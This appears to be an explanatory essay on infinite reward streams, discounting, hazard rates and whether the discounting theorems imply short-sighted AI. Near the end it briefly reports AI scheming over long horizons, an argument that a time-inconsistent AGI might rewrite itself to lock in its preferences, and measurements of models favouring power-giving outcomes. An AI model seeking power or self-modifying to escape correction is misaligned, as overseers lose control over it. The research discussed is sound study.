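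Otto Hölder proved that the real numbers are enough to represent an ordered group if and only if it is Archimedean. Pivato finds a drawback whether or not the utility of single-period rewards is Archimedean. If it is, enough periods barely above neutral outweigh any finite stretch of bliss, which resembles what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If it is not, the agent may sacrifice any number of good periods for a single supremely good one. Bounded real utilities avoid the second result but not the first.

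Pivato extends the theorem to streams that differ in infinitely many periods by adding a continuity axiom. Roughly, if one stream beats another over each finite set of periods in a large collection, it must win overall. Sums in a number system like the hyperreals then represent the ranking, but an ultrafilter determines which collections are large, so the agent has to choose the ultrafilter before it can state the axiom. *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion* (2003) similarly uses ultrafilters, which classify every set of dates as large or small, and filters, which can leave some sets unclassified.

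### Lexicographic and surreal values

A lexicographic utility can represent infinite values without an ultrafilter. It is a list of real numbers in which later entries only break ties. According to Pivato, Hahn's embedding theorem represents every linearly ordered abelian group this way, though the list may have infinitely many entries.

Two numbers are enough to value a stream that eventually repeats. Let m be the average reward over a repeating cycle. Subtract mT from the running total of rewards at each date T, and let c be the long-run average of these differences. The pair (m, c) then works like the number mω + c, where ω is infinite.

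| Stream | m | c |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) | 1 | −1 |
| a | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| b | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| p | 1/2 | 0 |
| q | 1/2 | 0 |

Putting a reward r in front of a stream leaves m unchanged and adds r − m to c. If two streams have the same m, c changes by the same amount for both, so their order stays the same. These infinite values represent the earlier explicit ranking of repeating streams, which is complete, patient and stationary. Infinite values alone therefore do not make a ranking violate stationarity, so the hyperreal ranking must violate it because of the ultrafilter.

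Lists of this kind cannot represent the value of every stream. Ord notes that a list that stands for a + bω + cω² cannot represent values between the finite numbers and the positive multiples of ω. One such value is √ω, which is roughly the value of a stream with a 1 in each square-numbered period and a 0 in all the others.

The surreal numbers, a larger system that John Conway constructed without an ultrafilter, do contain such values. Their ω is also more distinctive, which appeals to Ord because he knows of no principled reason to stop his sums at the hyperreal ω instead of another infinite hyperreal. But the agent still has to decide which surreal numbers to assign to p and q. If an explicit rule gave every stream a surreal value and satisfied finite anonymity and strong Pareto, comparing those values would give an explicit complete ranking that satisfied both conditions. The Lauwers–Zame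 theorem rules out such a ranking, whatever numbers the agent uses.

### Do the impatience theorems depend on real numbers?

Rizza argues that impossibility theorems in economics depend on the choice of mathematical tools. He begins with an example about information. Juan Dubra and Federico Echenique proved that if an agent always prefers more information to less, no real-valued function can represent its ranking of all possible states of information about an uncountable set of possibilities. They concluded that utility theory was unlikely to be useful for valuing information. Rizza replies that the problem lies only with the real numbers, because a suitable extension of the whole numbers can represent any complete ranking.

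Rizza says the same of reward streams. Koopmans himself wrote in 1960 that there is "not enough room in the set of real numbers" for all the levels of satisfaction an infinite future may bring. Rizza thinks that if equal treatment is ethically required, economists should choose numbers that permit it.

This is a good answer to Basu and Mitra, whose theorem concerns real-valued functions, but not to Diamond and Yaari or to Koopmans' 1972 theorem, because their axioms concern the ranking itself. An agent that adopts hyperreal values still violates continuity, and it also violates stationarity if it uses an ultrafilter. If every complete ranking can have a numerical representation, then having one does little to defend a ranking.

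Rizza also proves that there are uncountably many patient and strongly Paretian hyperreal sums, one for each infinite number at which the agent could stop adding. He presents this abundance as an advantage. But these sums rank p and q differently, depending on the remainder when we divide the stopping point by 4. Choosing a stopping point amounts to choosing an ultrafilter, and patience gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

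Lauwers adds that if nobody can explicitly describe a ranking, nobody can describe a function that represents it either. A utility function is attractive mainly because an agent can calculate with it, but that isn't possible with a function nobody can describe, so the agent has moved the arbitrary choice into its number system.

Ord accepts that his rankings must be either incomplete or arbitrary, and that overtaking is simpler for anyone who wants only a ranking. He defends hyperreal values as a way to say how good a stream is. By analogy, we could replace every statement about π with one about the areas of polygons that approach a circle, but mathematics would be much harder without π.

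His best example comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested that a civilisation with finite energy could live for ever by hibernating for longer and longer stretches. People usually take this future to be as valuable as one without hibernation. If the civilisation is awake only in periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with a reward of 1 each time, the total is about log₂ ω, which is infinite but infinitely smaller than ω. The comparison holds on every ultrafilter, so it involves no arbitrary choice.

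### Uncertain outcomes

An agent with hyperreal values can calculate expected utility by multiplying each stream's value by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of getting (1, 1, 1, ...) is worth ω/1,000, which is less than ω. If there were only one infinite value, that chance would be worth as much as getting the stream for certain. Alan Hájek has raised this objection to Pascal's wager. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) supports the use of expected utility without real-valued utilities more generally. Its utilities can be vectors instead of single real numbers, and an agent can still take their expectation when a gamble has finitely many outcomes.

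For such gambles, the expected value equals the value of the stream of expected rewards. Suppose a fair coin decides between p and q. The expected reward is 1/2 in every period, so the gamble is worth ω/2 on every ultrafilter, even though the comparison between p and q depends on the ultrafilter. An agent that only needs to rank such gambles could also apply the overtaking criterion to expected rewards.

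Expected utility theory has its own continuity axiom, which says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. If A is worth ω, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, the probability of A in that gamble would have to be 1/ω, which is infinitesimal and not a real number. Ord thinks we can either give up the axiom or allow infinitesimal probabilities.

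If probabilities can't be infinitesimal, the agent prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Ord suspects that the solution lies in limits on what morality can demand, which would sometimes permit people to choose the worse option. That may help a planner, but it doesn't help a single agent choosing among its own futures, because that agent faces no moral demand.

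Gambles with infinitely many outcomes are harder. In the St Petersburg gamble, the agent has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each prize contributes 1 to the expected value. If we add these contributions one prize at a time, the total is ω. If we go through the whole numbers in order and add a contribution only when we reach a possible prize, the total is about log₂ ω. Ord uses the second method, but a gamble's prizes, unlike periods, have no natural order.

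Ord's method makes the gamble exactly as good as the certain prospect of waking in periods 2, 4, 8 and so on for ever. Yet the gamble is certain to yield only a finite amount. A finite valuation would also be wrong because, for any finite number, a version of the gamble that stops after enough tosses has a higher expected value. His best guess is that we must give up the principle that a gamble is never worth more than every one of its possible outcomes, though he admits that this has a drawback.

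The problem remains even if we avoid hyperreal numbers and limit the reward in each period. Suppose an agent gets 1 in every period it is alive and has a 1/2 chance of living for 2 periods, a 1/4 chance of living for 4, and so on. Its expected rewards are 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and so on. Compare this with an endless life in which the agent wakes only in periods 2, 4, 8 and so on, and gets 1 each time. The running total of expected rewards in the first life is always at least 1 higher than the running total in the second. By the overtaking criterion, the agent therefore prefers a life that is certain to end to an endless one with an infinite total reward.

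## Is discounting for the risk that the stream ends a form of impatience?

An agent that discounts only because its stream of rewards may end is not impatient, although it can make the same choices as an impatient agent. Suppose that period 1 is certain and that the stream ends after each period with probability h, the hazard rate. Period 2 then happens with probability 1 − h, period 3 with probability (1 − h)², and so on. If the agent cares about the undiscounted total of the rewards it actually receives, a plan has the expected value

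Σ (1 − h)^(t−1) u(x_t)

where the sum runs over all periods. This is Koopmans' discounted sum with α = 1 − h. With h = 0.01, a plan that gives 1 in every period is worth 1/h = 100, which is also the expected number of periods.

The agent gives equal weight to every period that occurs. If two periods were certain to occur, it would not care whether it got 5 and then 1 or 1 and then 5. It prefers the plan (1, 0, 0, ...) to (0, 1, 0, ...) only because the first plan is certain to deliver its unit of reward, while the second delivers it with probability 0.99. Finite anonymity concerns rewards that arrive with certainty, so this preference does not violate it.

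The weights also depend on evidence. If the agent learns that h is 0.001 rather than 0.01, the weight on period 101 rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An agent that simply prefers earlier rewards has no reason to change that preference on learning this.

Risk changes how we should judge the forest example. With h = 0.01, the felling plan has an expected total of 30.25, against 25 for light cutting. The agent cares about the barren periods after period 158 but has only a 20 per cent chance of reaching them.

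The formula assumes that the agent is neutral about risks to its lifetime total. Suppose instead that each unit it receives reduces the value of a further small gain by 1 per cent. The agent receives late rewards only if it lives long, in which case its total is already large. With a reward of 1 in every period and h = 0.001, the weight on a small extra reward now falls by 1.1 per cent a period instead of 0.1 per cent. The agent still cares only about the total, so it has no time preference, but an observer could easily mistake its risk aversion for impatience.

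### From uncertain lifetimes to human extinction

Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, added the risk of death to the economic model of how people spend and save over their lives. He weighted the utility of consumption at each age by the probability of being alive and, separately, by a factor for time preference. Without the second factor, the agent discounts only for mortality, as in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*. An adult's risk of dying rises with age, so the survival probabilities do not fall at a constant rate.

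In *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources* (1979), Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal applied similar reasoning to humanity, treating extinction as a random event. They connected this reasoning to a thought experiment in which an impartial planner has an equal chance of being any person. This is impossible with infinitely many people, because equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1 and zero probabilities to 0. The planner can instead give everyone an equal chance conditional on their generation coming to exist. Each person's weight is then proportional to the probability that humanity survives until that person's birth.

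This works only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year and a constant number of births each year, the expected number is 1,000 years' worth of births. If births instead grow by 0.2 per cent a year, it is infinite.

The Stern Review's rate, also 0.1 per cent a year, implies that humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and will last about 1,000 more years on average. At this rate, a life that begins in about 690 years counts half as much as one that begins now. With a pure time preference of 2 per cent a year, a life that begins in only 35 years would count half as much. But the constant rate is hard to believe as a long-range forecast, because it implies that humanity has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, although people have already farmed for about that long.

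Official practice often combines both reasons for discounting. Oxera's *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting*, a consultancy report, has separate terms for "pure" time preference and for changing life chances. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, allows 0.5 per cent a year for pure time preference and 1 per cent for catastrophic risk. Experts disagree about the rate of pure time preference. In a survey of about 200 experts, published by Moritz Drupp and colleagues in 2018, the most common answer was zero, but the average was 1.1 per cent. Keeping the terms separate is useful because only the risk estimate is a prediction that evidence could show to be wrong.

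### What if the agent does not know the hazard rate?

Suppose an agent thinks that the annual risk of its reward stream ending is either 0.1 or 2 per cent, with equal probability. The longer the stream lasts, the more likely the lower figure becomes.

| Years from now | Chance that the stream lasts this long | Probability of the lower risk if it does | Estimated risk for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
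| 0 | 100% | 50% | 1.05% |
| 50 | 66% | 72% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 52% | 87% | 0.34% |
| 200 | 42% | 98% | 0.14% |
| 300 | 37% | 99.7% | 0.11% |

The last column shows the rate at which the agent, looking ahead from today, discounts from each year to the next. This rate falls because a stream with a high risk has usually ended by the later dates, so most of the weight on those dates comes from the possibility that the risk is low. If the agent applied the average risk of 1.05 per cent to every year, it would put the stream's chance of lasting 300 years at 4 per cent instead of 37 per cent.

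Martin Weitzman made this argument about uncertain discount rates in 1998. According to *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016), his result is that the effective rate approaches the lowest possible rate if each possible rate is constant. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) instead considers an agent that is sure its weights have the hyperbolic form 1/(1 + kt) but unsure of k. In the long run, this agent should use the probability-weighted harmonic mean of the possible values of k, rather than the lowest. If k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, that mean is 0.15.

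Uncertainty about the hazard rate can itself lead to hyperbolic discounting. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this to explain why people in experiments seem to discount at a rate that falls with delay. If the possible hazard rates are exponentially distributed with mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains that a constant discount rate is the special case in which the agent is certain of the hazard rate.

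A falling rate violates stationarity, but it need not make the agent abandon its plans. Suppose the agent considers every value of h between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance that period t happens is the average of (1 − h)^(t−1) over these values, which is 1/t. The agent prefers 1 unit in period 1 to 1.5 units in period 2, because the 1.5 units have an expected value of only 0.75. But it also prefers 1.5 units in period 31 to 1 unit in period 30. If it reaches period 30, the stream has already had 29 chances to end, so the agent now puts the risk that it ends before period 31 at only 1/31 and still waits for the 1.5 units.

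This agent is time-consistent but not time-invariant, because its past survival is evidence about its future. Past survival is irrelevant only when the hazard is constant and known, a property that *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes as memoryless. A patient agent therefore has a better reason to give up stationarity when its future is uncertain than when its rewards are sure to arrive. But uncertainty about the hazard does not justify people in reversing their plans when the time comes, unless they have learned something that raises their estimate of the risk.

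### Does the risk of an end avoid the theorems?

If the agent knows h and h is positive, it can avoid the problems that infinite streams raise. Its stream is certain to end, so every outcome is a finite stream, and the undiscounted sum satisfies the patient agent's axioms over a finite horizon. If rewards are bounded, every plan also has a finite expected total, so the agent can compare all its plans by these totals.

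This solution can fail when h is uncertain, even if the agent is sure that its stream will end. If h is uniform between 0 and 1, a reward of 1 in every period has the expected total

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

which is infinite. It grows very slowly, since the first million periods contribute only about 14.4. For a known h the expected duration is 1/h, and for an uncertain h it is the average of 1/h, which very small hazards can make infinite. Ord notes that this happens for a uniform distribution between zero and any upper limit, and for many other distributions that allow hazards arbitrarily close to zero. A known hazard that falls over time can have the same effect. If the risks after successive periods are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of reaching period t is again 1/t.

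Some distributions that allow tiny hazards still give a finite expected duration. *Why wait?* (2026) uses a Gamma distribution of hazards, with mean m and a number n that measures how tightly the hazards cluster around m. The chance of surviving to time t is then (1 + mt/n)^(−n). With a mean hazard of 1 per cent a year, the expected duration is 100 years if the hazard is known for certain, 200 years if n = 2, and 1,100 years if n = 1.1. If n = 1, which is Sozou's case, it is infinite. So the agent cannot tell from the average risk alone whether its expected total is finite. It also has to judge how likely extremely small hazards are, and it has little evidence about that.

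Even when the expected total reward is infinite, an agent can compare streams by their running totals of expected rewards. If the stream reaches period t with probability 1/t, the expected lead of a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) over b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., or about 0.69, so the agent prefers a. It also prefers p = (1, 0, 0, 1, ...) to q = (0, 1, 1, 0, ...), because p has an expected lead of about 0.44. The risk that the stream ends therefore settles some comparisons that patience alone does not.

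Other pairs remain unranked. One example starts with the two streams in which a reward of 1 switches from one stream to the other at dates 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and raises the second stream's first reward from 0 to 0.5. At late dates, the first stream's expected lead keeps moving between about −0.29 and 0.41, so neither stream stays ahead.

If there is any positive chance that the stream never ends, the agent must also evaluate endless streams, which are the subject of the theorems. Ord points out that the infinities return unless the agent is absolutely certain that its future is finite. Arrow's investment gives up 100 units now for 0.001 in every later period. An agent that is sure of a hazard of 0.1 per cent per period refuses, since the expected gain is only about 1 unit. But if it allows a one-in-a-million chance that the stream is endless, the expected gains overtake the loss after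 about 99 billion periods, so it should accept by the overtaking criterion.

The agent could instead value an endless stream only by its long-run level. If it also scales the totals of finite streams suitably, its preference has the form Chichilnisky proposed, with the weight θ on the long run equal to the probability that the stream never ends.

Reading θ as a probability removes one difficulty with the agent's preference. With θ = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, she planned to keep the forest after 64 periods but felled it when the time came. On this reading, if the stream survives 64 periods, θ rises from 0.1 to about 0.1745, just above the threshold for keeping the forest, so she keeps to her plan. The drawback is that, if the stream is endless, no finite number of periods matters to her.

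### Two agents with the same discount factor

Suppose two agents both use a discount factor of 0.999 and receive a reward of 1 in every period. One has no time preference but faces a 0.1 per cent risk after each period that its stream will end. The other is certain that its stream will continue but prefers earlier rewards. Both value their streams at 1,000.

If the first agent can permanently halve its risk, its discount factor rises to 0.9995 and its stream becomes worth 2,000. It should be willing to give up as much as 1,000 units today for that reduction. The second agent has no risk to reduce, so its discount factor stays the same.

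Time preference also makes an agent care less about a risk it does face. With a pure time preference of 2 per cent a period and the same 0.1 per cent risk, an agent values its stream at 47.7. Halving the risk raises this to 48.8, a gain of only about one period's reward.

A temporary reduction is worth much less to the first agent too. Removing the risk for only one period gains the agent 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. The gain would be 1 for any constant hazard h, because the agent removes a risk h of losing a future worth 1/h. If the hazard will soon fall permanently to 0.01 per cent, the future is worth 10,000, and removing this period's risk of 0.1 per cent is worth 10. An agent that expects safer times later therefore has more reason to protect itself now.

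A planner who discounts for extinction must adjust the discount factor when evaluating a policy that changes the risk. If the policy lowers the risk, keeping the factor fixed would leave out the policy's main benefit, which is that later periods become more likely to happen.

The first agent must also decide how good a period must be to be better than no period. As long as h is fixed, adding 10 to every reward raises the value of every plan by the same amount and changes no choices. But suppose the agent can halve a 0.1 per cent risk per period that the stream ends by giving up 0.6 of its reward in every period. If its normal reward is 1, its expected total falls from 1,000 to 800, so it refuses. If its normal reward is 11, the total rises from 11,000 to 20,800, so it accepts. If its rewards are below zero, it prefers the stream to end sooner. The second agent doesn't have to set this zero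 point, since nothing it does can change how long its stream lasts.

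## Do the theorems predict that advanced AI systems will be short-sighted?

These theorems might seem to imply that advanced AI systems will care little about the far future, since such systems will presumably be rational and rational preferences over endless rewards must discount. Whether this is true matters for safety, because a myopic system poses different risks from one that can scheme over long horizons, as Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*.

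Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the theorems do not say how much an agent must discount.

### How far ahead does a discounting agent look?

Koopmans' theorem allows any constant discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The weights 1, γ, γ², ... add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is often called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, so an endless reward of 1 per step is worth as much to the agent as 100 undiscounted rewards of 1. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, since the steps after the hundredth carry 37 per cent of the total weight.

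| Discount factor per step | Effective horizon in steps | If a step lasts one second | If a step lasts one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 seconds | 10 days |
| 0.99 | 100 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 months |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | Under 3 hours | 27 years |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 12 days | 2,700 years |

We can therefore infer little from a discount factor until we know how long a time step lasts. Small differences in the factor also matter when it is close to 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, endless reward stream by over 10 per cent.

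An agent that discounts may put off its rewards for ever. *Why wait?* considers an agent that can consume a resource or let it grow by a factor of A per step. If its reward is proportional to what it consumes, it consumes everything at once when γA is below 1 and never consumes anything when γA is above 1. With γ = 0.99 and growth of 2 per cent a step, γA is 1.0098, so the agent always prefers to wait another step.

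### Must a capable agent satisfy the axioms?

The theorems concern infinite reward streams. Over a finite horizon, the undiscounted sum satisfies all the patient agent's axioms, so an agent with a billion-step task can give every step equal weight.

A capable agent may also lack a property that the theorems assume, such as completeness, which means being able to compare any two outcomes. Many AI researchers accept the reward hypothesis, that we can express any goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that anyone who accepts this hypothesis can encode only goals that make every two outcomes comparable. Koopmans' theorem would not apply to a system whose goals leave some outcomes incomparable.

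Continuity fails if a system ranks one objective lexicographically above another. A robot taxi that treated safety this way would give up any gain in speed to avoid even the smallest loss of safety. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for decision processes with lexicographic objectives.

Stationarity is also open to doubt. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that economists' usual form of discounting does not follow from rationality, and that a rational artificial general intelligence would probably have time-inconsistent preferences. Such an agent would know that its later self will disagree with its plans, so it would have a reason to prevent the disagreement. If it could rewrite itself, it could permanently fix the weight it now gives to rewards on each calendar date, but its preferences would still not be stationary.

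*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) partly supports the reply that a system only has to satisfy the axioms approximately. For preferences over single dated rewards, it relates the size of an agent's violations of stationarity to how close its discounting is to exponential. But stationarity alone does not keep the discount factor below 1, so the agent could still be nearly or perfectly patient.

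### Deriving the discount factor for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward after each action and learns which actions lead to more reward. Its designers usually discount later rewards by a constant factor per step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that economists treat this factor as part of an agent's preferences, while designers often treat it as a setting to tune.

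Some researchers have asked what factor rational preferences would require. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for gambles over finite sequences of steps. They add memorylessness, the assumption that past events do not affect how the agent ranks gambles over future ones. They note that this resembles Koopmans' stationarity.

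Suppose that a step t comes before some future h. By memorylessness, the agent ranks gambles over futures in the same way with or without t in front. Two expected-utility functions that rank all gambles in the same way can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant. The utility of t followed by h must therefore be

u(t, h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier that works as a discount factor for that step. Koopmans' recursive form let the value of a stream depend on the value of its continuation in any increasing way, and gambles make that dependence linear. The agent from the discussion of Koopmans that values a stream at x1 + ¼(1 + x1) · U(x2, x3, ...) already has this form.

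The argument does not show that m(t) must be below 1. Koopmans' proof used sup-norm continuity to establish that bound. The continuity axiom for gambles concerns small changes in probabilities, not small changes in every reward of an endless stream, so it cannot establish the bound.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also show that a stronger axiom, additivity, forces the multiplier to be 1. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the future h or nothing. An additive agent is indifferent between getting an extra step t before h and getting t alone when the coin gives nothing. The expected utilities of these two options, ½(r(t) + m(t)u(h)) and ½r(t) + ½u(h), are equal only if m(t) = 1 or u(h) = 0. So over finite sequences, perfect patience follows from an axiom, just as discounting follows from Koopmans' axioms.

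*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) covers discounting and patience with a single axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting a step t in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by γ(t), which can be any number from 0 to 1, including 1. The axiom itself sets the upper limit, and Bowling and colleagues prove that without that limit, their axioms are equivalent to the expected-utility axioms plus memorylessness. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts their axiom to the common case of a fixed factor.

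Bowling and colleagues compare policies that run for ever by their expected totals after n steps. One policy is at least as good as another if its total is at least as high for every n after some point. When γ(t) is always 1, this is the catching-up rule applied to expected rewards. It favours a policy with a higher long-run average but, as we saw, cannot rank every pair. Their completeness axiom covers only finite histories, so a patient agent's preferences over endless histories are incomplete.

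### Can the factor be greater than 1?

Pitis works with endless processes from the start. He imagines an agent walking forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. The agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back. Staying forever on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100. Pitis shows that no model with three states and a fixed discount factor below 1 can match all the values he assigns to the agent's plans. With a factor of 0.9, in the model that gets the best plans right, staying on the high path is worth −30 and staying on the middle path is worth −20, which reverses their order.

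A fixed factor has this effect because it makes the value of staying on a path forever depend on how much value is lost by staying one step longer. For example, suppose the factor is 0.9 and the best plan from the high path is worth 70. If delaying that plan by one step lowers its value to 60, staying on the path forever must be worth 70 − 10/(1 − 0.9) = −30.

Pitis therefore lets the discount factor depend on the state and the action. He adds three axioms to those of expected utility. First, the agent must be indifferent between policies that produce the same process. Second, its plans must be dynamically consistent, which he compares to Koopmans' stationarity. Third, the value of following a policy for n steps before switching to another must approach the value of following it forever as n grows. This third axiom, horizon continuity, is a mild form of impatience. It requires discounting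 in the long run but allows a factor above 1 at some steps. For example, if the factor alternates between 1.2 and 0.8, each pair of steps multiplies later rewards by 0.96.

In earlier work, Meyer and Epstein derived a similar formula but concluded that the factor can never exceed 1. They assumed that every conceivable sequence has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. If a step had a factor of 2, its reward would have to be 0, because otherwise repeating it forever would have no finite value. Putting that step n times before a future worth 1 would then give a value of 2ⁿ, which exceeds any bound when n is large enough.

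Pitis replies that the agent may never be able to repeat the step. A chess program has no reason to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever. This seems right for an agent in a known environment. But a designer who wants preferences that apply to any environment has more reason to accept the bound. Economists have also moved towards a long-run condition. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Stachurski and Zhang require the discount factor to be below 1 only on average in the long run.

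| Source | Main condition beyond expected utility | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Memorylessness | Any positive number, and it may vary |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Additivity | Exactly 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues | Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1, and it may vary |
| Pitis | Dynamic consistency and horizon continuity | Any positive number, with discounting in the long run |

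An agent that serves several people may not fit any of these forms unless it keeps track of time. Suppose it gives equal weight to two goals, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and one with 0.99. Its combined factor rises from 0.945 between the first two steps to about 0.99 after a hundred, for the same reason that an agent unsure of its hazard rate discounts distant periods less steeply. If the agent forgets how much time has passed, it will return to 0.945 and change its plans. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that such an agent needs rewards that depend on more than its current state. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms under which how an agent treats time and risk can depend on its history while its plans stay consistent.

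### Why the training discount does not reveal a system's preferences

A system trained with a discount factor of 0.99 need not end up discounting by 1 per cent a step. Pitis shows that if preferences satisfy his axioms and have a best policy, then for any fixed discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, we can choose rewards that make that policy optimal.

A learner with a discount factor of 0, which considers only its next reward, can still choose actions for their long-term benefits. Suppose one action gives a benefit of 1 now, and another gives nothing now but leads to benefits worth 10 later. If the designers set the immediate reward at 1 for the first action and 10 for the second, the learner chooses the second because its reward already includes the later benefits.

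Training with a discount factor of 1 does not guarantee that a system will be patient in longer runs. If every training run ends after 100 steps, the rewards contain no information about how the system should weigh step 101. Its behaviour in longer runs depends on how it generalises from the shorter ones. Researchers therefore have to test the trained system itself to find out how it weighs time.

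### What language models choose

Most of these tests ask a language model to choose between money now and more money later. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used amounts of up to $1,000, delays from one month to 50 years, and 217 game settings. It fitted the hyperbolic form 1/(1 + kd) to the models' answers, where d is the delay and a higher k means steeper discounting. All the models discounted more steeply than people do.

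Two years later, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the opposite, that models were more patient than people. On a standard questionnaire with 27 choices and delays in days, the models' discount rate k was below 0.005, against about 0.013 for people. A reward loses half its value in about 77 days at the human rate and in more than 200 days at the models' rate. But the result was not stable, since asking for step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient.

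*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. From the answers, it estimated the delayed amount that each model valued the same as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit was generally better for larger models.

*Utility Engineering* takes this to imply that larger models place considerable weight on the future. But hyperbolic discounting can still be steep. With k = 1 per month, a hyperbolic discounter values $1,000 in 60 months at $16, while an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.99 per month values it at $547. The main analysis also left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so it provides little evidence of how common consistent time preferences are.

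*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests that few AI models discount future rewards as normative theory requires. It offered models a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a later one of roughly $25, $55 or $85. Under normative discounting, willingness to wait rises with the premium and falls with the delay, but most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

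It is also unclear whose preferences these tests measure. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and up to 20 cents now. The model's explanation for its answers was that it had no use for money and had estimated a discount rate typical of people. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but imitation of human preferences would explain why the results vary so much with how the question is worded.

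Preferring early money would not show that a model is impatient. At 5 per cent interest, $1,000 now becomes $1,276 in five years, so a patient agent that can invest should prefer $1,000 now to $1,200 in five years. The theorems concern rewards that already measure how good each period is, and none of these experiments isolates a model's attitude to the timing of such rewards.

Researchers also measure the longest tasks that AI systems can complete, often by how long a skilled person would take. This measures ability rather than patience. A system could complete a task that takes a person a whole day and still prefer small rewards now to large ones next year, and a patient system could be unable to follow a plan for ten minutes.

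Another experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues shows how a lack of ability can look like a preference. They gave 30 models 960 investment prompts that offered either $20,000 in 6 months or at least $100,000 in 10 years. When the prompt set a deadline of 1 to 5 years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, still chose the larger sum about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, so it was not showing patience. Only frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases.

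The same study changed the small model's time preference after training. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity raised the odds that it would prefer a long-term answer to a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Stronger interventions made its writing worse. This is early evidence from a single model, but it suggests that designers may be able to adjust a system's patience directly.

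### Pressures towards patience and towards short horizons

If the theorems do not determine how patient AI systems will be, training and selection will have more influence. A system working on a month-long project has to do preparatory work whose benefits come weeks later. Developers who keep the systems that succeed at such projects will tend to keep those that act patiently over a month. Training on goals with distant results should have a similar effect. But this process favors patience only over the length of the tasks. A system's attitude to the next century could be almost anything without affecting its results on a month-long project.

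Learning algorithms, however, create pressure toward impatience. Many of them estimate the value of a state by adding its reward to the current estimate for the next state, multiplied by the discount factor γ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that when γ is below 1, each update shrinks the differences between estimates, so they converge. In the worst case, an update removes only a fraction 1 − γ of the error. At that rate, cutting the error to one hundredth of its size takes 459 updates when γ is 0.99 and about 4.6 million when γ is 0.999999. When γ is 1, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

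Developers may also want a short-sighted system and reward each action only for its immediate results. But if the people who assign the rewards consider what an action will lead to, the system can still learn far-sighted plans from immediate rewards, as in the example with a discount factor of 0.

For tasks that people will pay for, developers probably have more reason to make systems patient than impatient. They can work around slow convergence by redesigning the rewards, but customers have little use for a system that abandons long projects.

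### Power, shutdown and changes to values

*Utility Engineering* connects time preference to power-seeking by suggesting that, as models develop more complex time preferences, we should ask whether they also adopt values tied to longer-term risks. It scored possible outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and compared the scores with the models' preferences. Models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion. Larger models generally disfavoured coercive power, though some capable ones did not.

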